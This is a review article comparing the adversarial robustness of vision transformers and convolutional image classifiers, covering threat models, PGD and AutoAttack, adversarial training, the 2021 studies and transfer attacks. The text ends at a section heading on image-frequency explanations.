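# Adversarial robustness of vision transformers compared with convolutional networks

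## Adversarial examples, the two kinds of network, and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The field's main benchmark is ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks. Someone who knows a network's inner workings can make it misclassify a picture by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and a network is robust to the extent that it still classifies such pictures correctly.

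For most of the 2010s these networks were convolutional, which means they process an image by sliding small filters across it. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) then applied a transformer, the architecture behind language models, directly to a sequence of image patches. After pretraining on large datasets, this vision transformer (ViT) performed about as well as the best convolutional networks and took much less computation to train. Since 2021 researchers have disagreed over whether ViTs are also harder to fool than convolutional networks. Much of the disagreement arises because studies measured robustness differently and compared networks that differed in more than architecture.

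### What the attacker may change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For an image x and a wrong class, they searched for the smallest change r, in Euclidean length, that made the network assign x + r to that class while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They made AlexNet, an early convolutional network, classify a range of photographs as ostriches with an average distortion of 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps between black and white. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. In their tests on handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the pictures hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%, while adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced it to zero. Many of the examples also fooled other networks, including ones trained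 on different images. The definition has changed little since then. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that differs from a real one by a small, well-crafted perturbation.

A "small" change has to be quantified, because an attacker with no limits could swap the cat for a dog. A claim about robustness therefore means little without a threat model, the set of changes the attacker may make. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines this set as all images z, with pixel values between 0 and 1, whose distance from the original x is at most a radius ε. The distance is usually a norm of the change: ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value, ℓ2 is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and ℓ1 is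 the sum of the absolute changes.

A colour image of 224×224 pixels, the usual ImageNet input, has 150,528 values, three per pixel. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, test at radii of 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 75 for ℓ1. Some arithmetic shows how differently these limits bind:

| Limit | Radius | Change spread evenly over all values | Change concentrated on few values |
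|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 4 grey levels each | still at most 4 grey levels each |
| ℓ2 | 2 | about 1.3 grey levels each | 4 values go from 0 to 1 |
| ℓ1 | 75 | about 0.13 grey levels each | 75 values (25 whole pixels) go from 0 to 1 |

None of these sets contains another. A change of four grey levels everywhere has an ℓ2 length of about 6 and an ℓ1 sum of about 2,360, both far above the other two limits. A single pixel that flips from black to white exceeds the ℓ∞ limit but satisfies the other two. A network can therefore withstand one kind of change and fail on another.

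Two studies can both report "ℓ∞ robustness" but measure quite different things if their radii differ greatly. Ordinary 8-bit storage keeps each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a grey level is one step on that scale. A radius of 4/255 is therefore four grey levels, about 16 times larger than a radius of 0.001, which is about a quarter of one level. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that 8-bit images discard everything finer than 1/255. A change of 0.001 exists only in the decimal numbers that go straight into the network, and saving the result as a normal picture file would round it away.

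Patch attacks limit the area of the image that can change, but not how much each pixel in that area changes. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) replaced part of the image with a single sticker, optimized to raise the average probability of a chosen class over many images, positions, sizes and rotations. When they put the printed sticker on a table next to a banana, VGG16, a convolutional network, switched from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. A sticker that has to work on any scene must be fairly large, but one made for a single image and a known position can be much smaller.

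### How an attack searches

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy also proposed an explanation for why tiny changes to the input have such large effects. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, then shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn. The ℓ∞ size of the change is ε for any n, but its effect on the sum grows with n. With 150,528 inputs and ε = 4/255, the sum rises by about 2,360m. Shifts with random signs would mostly cancel out. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are linear enough for the same method to work, and used it to build an attack called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

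Projected gradient descent (PGD) makes the same kind of move repeatedly, in smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. The update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

where L is the loss, θ the network's weights, y the correct label, α the step size and S the set of permitted changes. The symbol Π stands for projection back into the permitted set. For ℓ∞ that is simple clipping: any value that has strayed more than ε from its original goes back to the limit. With ε = 4/255 and α = 1/255, a value that starts at its original level and keeps moving the same way reaches its cap after four steps and stays there. Attackers often begin from a random point within the limit and may restart several times.

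Mądry, Makelov and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. Because the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, the team conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much better adversarial examples. The conjecture has held up fairly well for networks trained with their method, but it was too optimistic as a general rule for testing any network.

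PGD is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker has at most the network's outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on one network and tries them on another.

### Why robust accuracy is easy to overstate

Clean accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a particular attack. Robust accuracy is an upper bound on the network's true robustness, because a better attack may succeed on images where this one failed, so a weak attack makes any network look robust.

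Gradient attacks fail most badly when the gradient carries no useful information. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from a single conference and found that seven relied on this effect. Some had steps with no proper derivative, some added randomness, and some ran such long computations that gradients vanished or exploded. By adapting their attacks to each defense, they broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. They also listed signs that something is wrong with an attack: one step works better than many, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or a larger radius does not bring more success. With no limit on the size of the perturbation, an attack should reduce any network's accuracy to 0%.

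Nobody has to design such a defense on purpose. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability p_y that the network gives to the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the image is

$$(p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

where the z are the network's raw class scores. When the network is very confident, p_y is close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, and the whole expression rounds to zero. PGD then has nothing to follow. Multiplying all scores by a large constant produces this state without altering a single decision. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32-pixel images, Croce and Hein tested one defense that kept 89.48% accuracy under a cross-entropy attack and 0% under a better one. It follows that two architectures whose scores merely differ in scale could differ under PGD without differing in robustness.

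Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that starts at twice the radius and halves whenever progress stalls.
- APGD-T runs the same search on a loss that does not change when someone rescales the scores, and steers in turn towards each of the nine likeliest wrong classes.
- FAB-T looks for the smallest change that carries the image over the boundary into a wrong class, instead of the highest loss within a fixed radius.
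- Square Attack is a black-box random search with 5,000 queries and no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the attacks on 49 deterministic models from published defenses. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 models. They presented the set of attacks as a minimum test, and most later work on ImageNet uses it that way, commonly on 5,000 validation images chosen by RobustBench, a public leaderboard.

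The choice of attack can also reverse a ranking. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) compared a medium and a large XCiT, a kind of transformer. The large one was more accurate under ten steps of PGD (52.22% to 51.50%) but less accurate under APGD-CE (46.14% to 47.58%). They also checked that AutoAttack is not unusually weak against transformers. Their small XCiT still classified 2,345 of 5,000 images correctly after the two APGD attacks. FAB-T then caused one more error, and Square Attack caused none. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it should have caused more errors if misleading gradients had weakened the other attacks.

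### Training on adversarial examples

Standard training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on ordinary images. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, lowers the loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximization is an attack, and the outer minimization is training. For each batch of images, a program runs a few steps of PGD against the current network and updates the weights on the results. The defense in Athalye and colleagues' survey that worked this way did not rely on useless gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The method lowers clean accuracy. The small XCiT of Debenedetti and colleagues reached 80.36% after standard training and 72.34% after adversarial training.

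Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation, because every attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. With N steps, training takes roughly N times as long. This soon becomes impractical on ImageNet. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) used 30 steps, and training one ResNet-101, a convolutional network, took about 38 hours on 128 GPUs.

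Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that a single step can be enough if it starts from a random point. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, one-step training from the unchanged image gave 0% accuracy under PGD. A random start raised this to 44% in the same 12 minutes, and a somewhat larger step raised it to 46%. They describe this as on a par with multi-step training, though seven-step training with the same speed-ups reached about 51% in 69 minutes. They call the failure behind the 0% result catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to withstand the one-step attack but not stronger ones. Catastrophic overfitting recurred when they made the step too large.

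ImageNet studies therefore train with one to three attack steps. Singh and colleagues use two steps of APGD. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal mostly used one. With one step, their large XCiT looked less robust than the medium one, reaching 43.78% under AutoAttack against 45.24%, but with two steps the large model reached 47.60%.

### One image through a ResNet-50 and a ViT

ResNet-50 is the convolutional network that appears most often in these comparisons. It receives the image as a grid of 224×224 positions with three numbers at each. The first layer slides 64 filters of 7×7 pixels across the image, two pixels at a time, which produces a 112×112 grid with 64 numbers per position. A pooling layer keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood and halves the grid to 56×56. The next 16 blocks are grouped into four stages. Each block applies a 1×1, a 3×3 and another 1×1 convolution and adds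 the result back to the block's input, a shortcut that makes deep networks easier to train. The grid shrinks to 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7 over the stages, while the numbers per position grow from 256 to 2,048. The network averages the last grid into 2,048 numbers, which a linear layer turns into 1,000 class scores. A 3×3 convolution mixes each position only with its immediate neighbours, so distant parts of the picture affect each other only after many layers.

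A ViT with 16×16-pixel patches divides the same image into 14×14 = 196 non-overlapping squares. In general, an image of height H and width W gives HW/P² patches of side P. Each patch holds 16×16×3 = 768 numbers, and a linear map shared by all patches turns them into a token, a vector of 384 numbers in small models and 768 in the "base" size. A learned class token brings the total to 197 tokens. Self-attention on its own treats its input as an unordered set, so each token receives a position embedding, a learned vector for its place in the image.

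The tokens then pass through a stack of identical blocks, usually 12. The first half of a block is self-attention. Three learned matrices turn every token into a query, a key and a value. With these stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the layer computes

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The product QKᵀ holds a score for every pair of tokens. Dividing by the square root of d_k, the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing so large that the softmax saturates and its gradients become tiny. The softmax turns each token's row of scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the token's output is the weighted average of all the values. Several of these "heads", each with its own matrices, run in parallel. The second half of the block is a small two-layer network (an MLP) that processes each token separately. Each half normalizes its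 input first, then adds its output back to the original input. At the end, a classifier produces the 1,000 scores from the class token alone.

Any patch can therefore influence any other from the first block on, and the weights for this depend on the image, whereas a convolution applies the same filter to every image. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens, so 197 tokens give about 39,000 pairs. Vision transformers use patches because making every pixel a token would give 2.5 billion pairs.

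Several other designs recur in the literature. DeiT is a ViT trained on ImageNet alone, with heavy augmentation (strong random alteration of the training images) to make up for having less data. Swin computes attention only within small windows, and shifts the windows between layers so that information can cross their borders. XCiT computes attention between feature channels instead of between patches, and uses small convolutions to pass information between neighbouring patches. MLP-Mixer keeps the patches but replaces attention with small fully connected networks that work across them. PoolFormer replaces attention with average pooling. ConvNeXt is a 2022 convolutional network that started from a ResNet and adopted design features from transformers. Its "isotropic" version has the layout of a ViT, with convolutions in place of attention. The designs also differ in the stem, the first layers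 that turn pixels into features.

### What else can differ

If a publicly available ViT and ResNet differ in robustness, architecture is only one possible cause, because the models may also differ in size and pretraining. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) compared publicly available models that differed in both. The largest ViT had 304 million parameters and was pretrained on 14 million images, while ShuffleNet, one of the convolutional networks, had 2 million parameters and no pretraining. But one of the ResNet-50s was pretrained on 940 million images, so the imbalance did not always favour the transformers.

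Differences in size and data are easy to spot. Networks can also differ in their training recipe, which includes the augmentation, the optimizer and settings such as weight decay, the starting weights, and the length of training. The activation function, the simple nonlinear function between layers, is formally part of the network, but a designer can swap it without changing the convolutions or the attention, and it affects robust accuracy too. With adversarial training, the radius and the number of attack steps can also differ.

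Training choices can change robust accuracy substantially. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal changed only the training recipe of an XCiT, and its robust accuracy shifted by 13 percentage points. When Singh, Croce and Hein lengthened adversarial training of a small ViT from 50 to 300 passes over the data, its robust accuracy rose from 39.2% to 44.0%.

Shao and colleagues chose models that their own designers had tuned separately, rather than training every network the same way. They argued that a single setting can suit one architecture better than another. Their concern is fair, because a training recipe developed for ResNets may handicap a transformer, and vice versa. But with separate tuning, architecture, data and recipe can all differ at once, so the comparison cannot show which of them made the difference.

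## The first studies of 2021 and their claim that transformers are more robust

In 2021, at least seven research groups tested whether vision transformers were harder to fool than convolutional networks. Five reported that they were, and two disagreed. Almost all the networks had received only standard training, and most were public checkpoints, the saved weights that designers release for download. The attacks' radius, the most they could change any pixel value, ranged from a tenth of a grey level to about 16 grey levels. Much of the disagreement disappears when the results are sorted by radius.

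### The case for transformers

Shao and colleagues made the fullest case, in a paper they first posted in March 2021. They ran AutoAttack on 1,000 ImageNet test images for each of about 25 networks. In names such as ViT-B/16, the letter gives the size (small, base or large) and the number gives the side of a patch in pixels. These are some of their results, in per cent:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.001 | Radius 0.003 | Radius 0.01 |
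|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-SAM-B/16 | 76.7 | 59.8 | 26.0 | 0.1 |
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6 | 48.1 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 39.8 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 73.8 | 34.5 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16-Res | 84.0 | 27.7 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| SEResNet50 | 75.7 | 21.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 81.3 | 20.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 15.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6 | 13.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 80.1 | 12.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
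| ResNet50-swsl | 81.2 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Swin-S | 81.8 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

ViT-SAM is a ViT trained only on ImageNet, using sharpness-aware minimization, which favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. ViT-B/16-Res takes its tokens from the features of a ResNet, and T2T-ViT builds tokens by repeatedly merging neighbouring ones. SEResNet50 is a ResNet that also computes a weight for each feature channel. The 2022 revision added ConvNeXt to the comparison.

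At a radius of 0.001, the small ViT kept 48.1% accuracy and ResNet50-32x4d kept 13.2%. At 0.01, about two and a half grey levels, no network in the study kept more than 0.8%. Shao and colleagues checked that the attack had not stopped too early on the transformer. As they added PGD steps, the loss of ViT-S/16 levelled off well below that of a ResNet-18.

They drew two further conclusions from the same figures. Convolutional parts seemed to reduce robustness, since ViT-B/16 fell from 39.8% to 27.7% when its tokens came from ResNet features. Pretraining on ordinary images did not seem to explain the lead, because ResNet50-swsl was trained on 940 million extra images and still did worse than a ResNet-18 trained on none (8.1% against 14.3%). They attributed the lead to the image frequencies that each kind of network relies on, and supported this with a frequency-filtered attack.

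Swin-S was more robust than SEResNet50 under PGD but less robust under AutoAttack. With 40 steps of PGD at the same radius, Swin-S kept 40.0% accuracy and SEResNet50 kept 35.4%. AutoAttack cut Swin-S to 7.9% and SEResNet50 to 21.6%. With PGD alone, Swin-S would have counted as further evidence that transformers are more robust, and several of the other studies relied mainly on PGD.

### A guarantee as well as an attack

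Robust accuracy under an attack is only an upper bound. Shao and colleagues also computed guaranteed minimums, with a method called denoised randomized smoothing. It wraps the classifier f in a new classifier g. To classify an image, g adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ many times, passes each noisy copy through a denoising network and then through f, and returns the most frequent answer. If the top class comes up with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no change shorter than

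$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

in ℓ2 can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, the value in the study, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.32. The guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty, because g estimates p_A and p_B from samples. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of images that g classifies correctly with a guarantee at least that large:

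| Network inside g | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.4 | Radius 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM-ViT | 63.2% | 53.6% | 35.6% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 63.5% | 49.5% | 26.0% |
| ViT-S/16 | 59.4% | 44.2% | 20.4% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 51.6% | 39.2% | 18.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 45.8% | 31.4% | 12.7% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 40.4% | 33.5% | 18.2% |

The column for 0.4 allows a comparison between the two experiments. Changing every pixel value by 0.001 gives an ℓ2 length of 0.39, so a guarantee at 0.4 covers every change the ℓ∞ attack at 0.001 could make. Within the limits of the sampling, the smoothed ResNet-50 is therefore guaranteed at least 31% accuracy under that attack, more than twice what ResNet50-32x4d kept without smoothing.

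Plain ViTs also lead in this test, and a better attack cannot invalidate its guarantees. But the guarantees depend on how accurately f classifies images after Gaussian noise is added and the denoiser is applied. With the denoiser and no attack, ViT-S/16 classified 64.8% of noisy images correctly, compared with 47.8% for the ResNets. This 17-point gap is larger than the 13-point gap at radius 0.4, so the certified lead is largely due to the ViTs' greater tolerance of noise. Shao and colleagues also found the denoiser harder to train for the ResNet, so some of the lead may be due to the denoiser.

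### The same claim from other attacks

Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, also concluded that transformers are more robust, using images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. Under 20 steps of PGD at 0.3 of a grey level, ViT-B/16 misclassified 63.6% of the images and ResNet-50 misclassified 86.3%. At three grey levels, every network they tested misclassified at least 99%.

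With perturbations of up to a tenth of a grey level, transformers sometimes did worse than convolutional networks. A ViT-L/16 without extra pretraining misclassified 44.9% of images, compared with 35.8% for ResNet-50. Benz and colleagues interpreted this as lower robustness at very small radii, but their figures include images that the networks misclassify without any attack, which were 20.8% for this ViT and 7.0% for ResNet-50. The attack itself therefore added about 24 percentage points for the ViT and 29 for the ResNet.

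They also used the C&W attack to search for the smallest ℓ2 change that fools each network. The changes it found had an average length of 0.468 for ViT-B/16 and 0.371 for ResNet-50, but only 0.335 for the ViT-L/16 without extra pretraining. The gap appeared larger under attacks that use only the network's outputs. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted class, needed changes of length 7.4 for the pretrained ViT-L/16 and 1.7 for ResNet-50, though this test used only 100 images.

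*Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) reported more mixed results. It compared ten networks on 1,000 images that all of them classified correctly, so differences in clean accuracy could not distort the comparison. The abstract describes both plain and hybrid transformers as more robust than convolutional networks. Under ℓ∞ PGD, however, the ResNets matched ViT-L/16 and beat ViT-B/16, and under FGSM they beat the small and base ViTs. At 4/255, every network's error rate was between 98.4% and 100%, too close to separate the families.

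Aldahdooh and colleagues found that hybrids of transformers and convolutional networks did best under several attacks, including PGD with an ℓ2 limit, whereas Shao and colleagues had found that convolutional parts made transformers weaker. When an attack succeeded on every image, Aldahdooh and colleagues ranked the networks by how visible the changes were and how widely they spread over the image's frequencies, though a wide spread is at best indirect evidence of robustness.

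### Two dissenting studies

In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) matched the networks more carefully, comparing ViTs with ResNets of similar size and the same pretraining data (ImageNet alone, the larger ImageNet-21k, or JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million images). The attacks could change each pixel value by one grey level. FGSM was more effective against ViTs than against ResNets in several comparisons, but that difference disappeared under PGD. In their summary, they call the two kinds of network "equally vulnerable" to PGD.

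Some of their own results favour transformers more than that summary suggests. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, the ViTs were considerably more robust to PGD than ResNets of the same size. More pretraining data also made networks more robust, contrary to Shao and colleagues' conclusion. However, the PGD attack in these tests was weak, because it took eight steps of an eighth of a grey level, and a pixel value could reach the limit only if all eight steps changed it in the same direction.

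*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) concluded that transformers offer no extra security against an attacker who has the weights. On ImageNet, with pixel changes of up to 0.062 (about 16 grey levels), the PGD, C&W and APGD attacks each reduced all seven networks tested to 0% accuracy.

Four of these studies happen to include a pretrained ViT-B/16 and some form of ResNet-50, so one can line their results up by radius:

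| Radius in grey levels | Study and attack | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | Shao and colleagues, AutoAttack | 39.8% | 13.2% |
| 0.3 | Benz and colleagues, PGD | 36.4% | 13.7% |
| 0.77 | Shao and colleagues, AutoAttack | 5.4% | 0.2% |
| 1 | Benz and colleagues, PGD | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 4 | Aldahdooh and colleagues, PGD | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 16 | Mahmood and colleagues, PGD | 0.0% | 0.0% |

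The studies barely contradict each other. The ViT has a large lead when pixels may change by a quarter of a grey level, a lead of a few points at one level, and none at four. Four grey levels is the usual test on ImageNet, and attacks of that size defeat both networks. Whether transformers are "more robust" on this evidence depends on whether one counts changes too small to be preserved in an ordinary image file. Tests with such small changes measure how far the nearest adversarial example lies from the image, which is a real property of a network, but they provide little evidence about security.

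### Occlusion, noise and blur are a separate matter

Some of the best-known claims of 2021 concern image damage that wasn't optimized to fool the network. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) blacked out random patches of ImageNet images. With half the patches removed, ResNet-50 classified 0.1% of the images correctly, while DeiT-S, which is about the same size, classified 70% correctly. With 90% removed, DeiT-B still classified 37% correctly.

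The difference is striking, but the black squares coincided with the 16×16-pixel grid that the transformers use. A ViT therefore receives some blank tokens and the rest intact, while for a convolutional network the squares create artificial edges all over the picture. Naseer and colleagues also say that ViTs withstand adversarial perturbations better, but that training a ViT to focus on shape removes this advantage.

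Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, compared ViTs with convolutional networks on common corruptions such as noise and blur, on shifts in the kind of image, and on "natural adversarial examples", which are unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Bhojanapalli and colleagues point out that the standard set of these photographs was chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them, which may make the set harder for ResNets.

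Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested the same networks on corrupted images and adversarial examples. Their corruption benchmark applies 15 kinds of damage at five strengths. When trained only on ImageNet, ViTs did worse than ResNets of similar size on this benchmark but better under PGD. They overtook the ResNets on corruptions only after pretraining on larger datasets. Results on noise or occlusion are therefore poor evidence about adversarial robustness, and vice versa.

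### Does the lead belong to the architecture?

The measurements show that these ViTs did better, but they are much weaker evidence that ViTs are inherently more robust. The clearest evidence against that inference is in the tables of Shao and colleagues, which include several networks with the same architecture but different training. At a radius of 0.001, ViT-B/16 kept 39.8% accuracy after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, DeiT-B/16 kept 20.4%, and the version trained with sharpness-aware minimization kept 59.8%. Training alone moved one architecture by 39 points, nearly as much as the 43 points between the best ViT and the best purely convolutional network, which Shao and colleagues list as their first finding.

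Not all networks with self-attention were more robust than the convolutional ones, either. DeiT-B/16 fell just below SEResNet50. The four Swin models kept between 2.4% and 7.9%, and the two larger ones did worse than every convolutional network in the study. Shao and colleagues attributed this to Swin's local attention windows. That may be right, but Swin also differs from a ViT in its layout and training. MLP-Mixer has no self-attention, yet it kept 34.5%, more than the standard versions of DeiT at any size. If some part of the architecture improves robustness, it could be something other than self-attention.

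Model size does not fully explain the difference in robustness. ViT-S/16 has 49 million parameters, about twice as many as ResNet50-32x4d, but it also beat ViT-B/16, which has 87 million. VGG16 has 138 million and kept 16.7%. The effect of pretraining is less clear. Shao and colleagues ruled it out from results on convolutional networks, but it may affect transformers differently. Benz and colleagues found that PGD at 0.3 of a grey level fooled ViT-L/16 on 60.1% of images with extra pretraining and 77.0% without. They warned that with public models it is "nearly impossible to rule out all other factors".

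Benz and colleagues did run one comparison with size and data held equal, on a toy problem. Three networks, each with just under 5 million parameters, learned to tell one picture of a vertical stripe from one picture of a horizontal stripe. The C&W attack needed a change of length 12.6 to fool the convolutional network, 25.1 for a fully connected one and 27.8 for the ViT. The change that fooled the convolutional network repeated the wrong stripe across the whole image. Benz and colleagues connect this to shift invariance, because a network that recognizes a stripe anywhere gives an attacker many places to put one. The idea is interesting, but two pictures are weak evidence for it, and they themselves call the link vague.

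Shao and colleagues also tried adversarial training, on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255. After 20 passes over the data, a ViT kept 47.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and a large convolutional network, WideResNet-34-10, kept 48.4%. The ViT had the advantage of pretraining on ImageNet and was more accurate on clean images (85.9% to 80.3%), but it was no longer more robust. This test was small and preliminary, but it fits the objection that Bai and colleagues raised later in 2021, after training both families under the same settings.

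The evidence supports a narrower claim, that plain ViTs trained with several quite different recipes were more robust than most convolutional checkpoints of the time at very small perturbation radii. Architecture may be part of the explanation.

### Attacks that cross from one family to the other

Mahmood and colleagues also tested transfer attacks, which need no access to the target's weights, at a radius of 0.062. For each pair of networks, they took 1,000 images that both classified correctly, used three attacks on one network to alter them, and recorded the highest success rate the altered images achieved against the other. Their study also included Big Transfer (BiT) networks, which are ResNets pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

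| Examples made on | Fooled ViT-B/16 | Fooled BiT-50x1 | Fooled ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 90.9% | 40.0% | 43.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | – | 40.8% | 44.0% |
| BiT-50x1 | 9.8% | – | 24.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8% | 55.3% | – |
| ResNet-152 | 25.9% | 54.1% | 89.4% |

Adversarial examples transfer well between models of the same family and much less well between families. Examples from ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-50 nearly twice as often as the reverse. Benz and colleagues, Shao and colleagues, and Aldahdooh and colleagues all found the same asymmetry. Bhojanapalli and colleagues did too, but with perturbations of one grey level they found hardly any transfer, with accuracy falling by at most 2.5 points from ViT to ResNet and 0.6 points from ResNet to ViT.

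The weak transfer between transformers and convolutional networks is doubtful evidence that attention and convolution produce very different networks, though people often interpret it that way. BiT-50x1 and ResNet-50 are both convolutional, yet adversarial examples from the first fooled the second only 24.7% of the time, less often than examples from a ViT did. Differences in training and normalization may make networks differ as much as attention does.

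Because adversarial examples transfer poorly between transformers and convolutional networks, a simple possible defence is to keep one of each and pick one at random to classify each image. If an attacker fools a ViT-L/16 every time and the same examples fool a large BiT network 26.3% of the time, the attack succeeds on about 63% of images. Accuracy under attack then seems to rise from 0% to 37%, with no loss on clean images.

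The flaw is that the attacker need not attack only one network. Mahmood and colleagues built an attack that adds the gradients of both and steps along the sign of

$$G = \sum_{k} \alpha_k \frac{\partial L_k}{\partial x} + \sum_{v} \alpha_v\, \phi_v \odot \frac{\partial L_v}{\partial x}$$

where k runs over the convolutional networks and v over the transformers, L is each network's loss, and the α are weights that the attacker chooses. The map φ_v follows attention through the transformer's layers and gives more weight to the pixels it attends to, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. On ImageNet this attack succeeded 91.8% of the time.

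The attack needs both sets of weights, and the mixture did much better against attackers without them. Mahmood and colleagues tried RayS, an attack that searches by querying the system, with up to 10,000 queries per image. The mixture raised robust accuracy by 66.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 32.1 points on ImageNet. When they let an attacker train a substitute network on the system's answers for the whole CIFAR-10 training set, the mixture's robust accuracy was still 57%, 26.2 points higher than a single model's.

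I would not credit all of this to mixing architectures. A system that picks its network at random gives inconsistent answers, which alone can mislead an attacker who relies on queries. An attacker who guesses which architectures the mixture contains could also train a substitute for each and combine their gradients, since adversarial examples transfer so well between networks of the same family.

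All these networks had standard training. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, asked what happens after adversarial training. They trained 36 architectures at a radius of 2/255 with a fast method that uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the attack. For the transfer test they built examples at 16/255 on four small networks and tried them on eight larger ones. The average accuracy of the targets was:

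| Examples made on | Targets with adversarial training | Targets with standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with adversarial training | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Networks with standard training | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Adversarial training protected the targets fairly well against examples from ordinary networks, but not against those from other adversarially trained networks. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained networks come to rely on the same large features, such as an ostrich's head and legs, so a change that disrupts these features in one network disrupts them in others. The test radius was eight times the training radius, so the results don't show that the targets fail within the limit they trained for. Among the exceptions, attacks made on a standard ViT-Tiny worked better against a standard ViT-B/16 than attacks made on an adversarially trained ViT-Tiny.

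The asymmetry seen in 2021 also disappears in their data. On average across their pairs of adversarially trained networks, ViT-B/16 had 19% accuracy on examples from convolutional networks, and the convolutional targets had 24% on examples from ViT-Tiny. The reversal may not be general, because the only transformer used as a source was a small one. Mixing families would still help somewhat, because ViT-B/16 had just 6.9% accuracy on examples from the adversarially trained ViT-Tiny.

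## Explanations by image frequency

Plain ViTs are more robust than convolutional networks at very small perturbation radii. Shao and colleagues and Benz and colleagues both attributed this to convolutional networks relying more on fine patterns that people barely notice, which attacks exploit. Other researchers suggested that transformers rely on these patterns less because attention averages over the image, which smooths away fine detail. There is fairly good evidence that the networks differ in the detail they use, but weaker evidence that attention causes this difference or that the difference explains robustness.

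### Low and high frequencies

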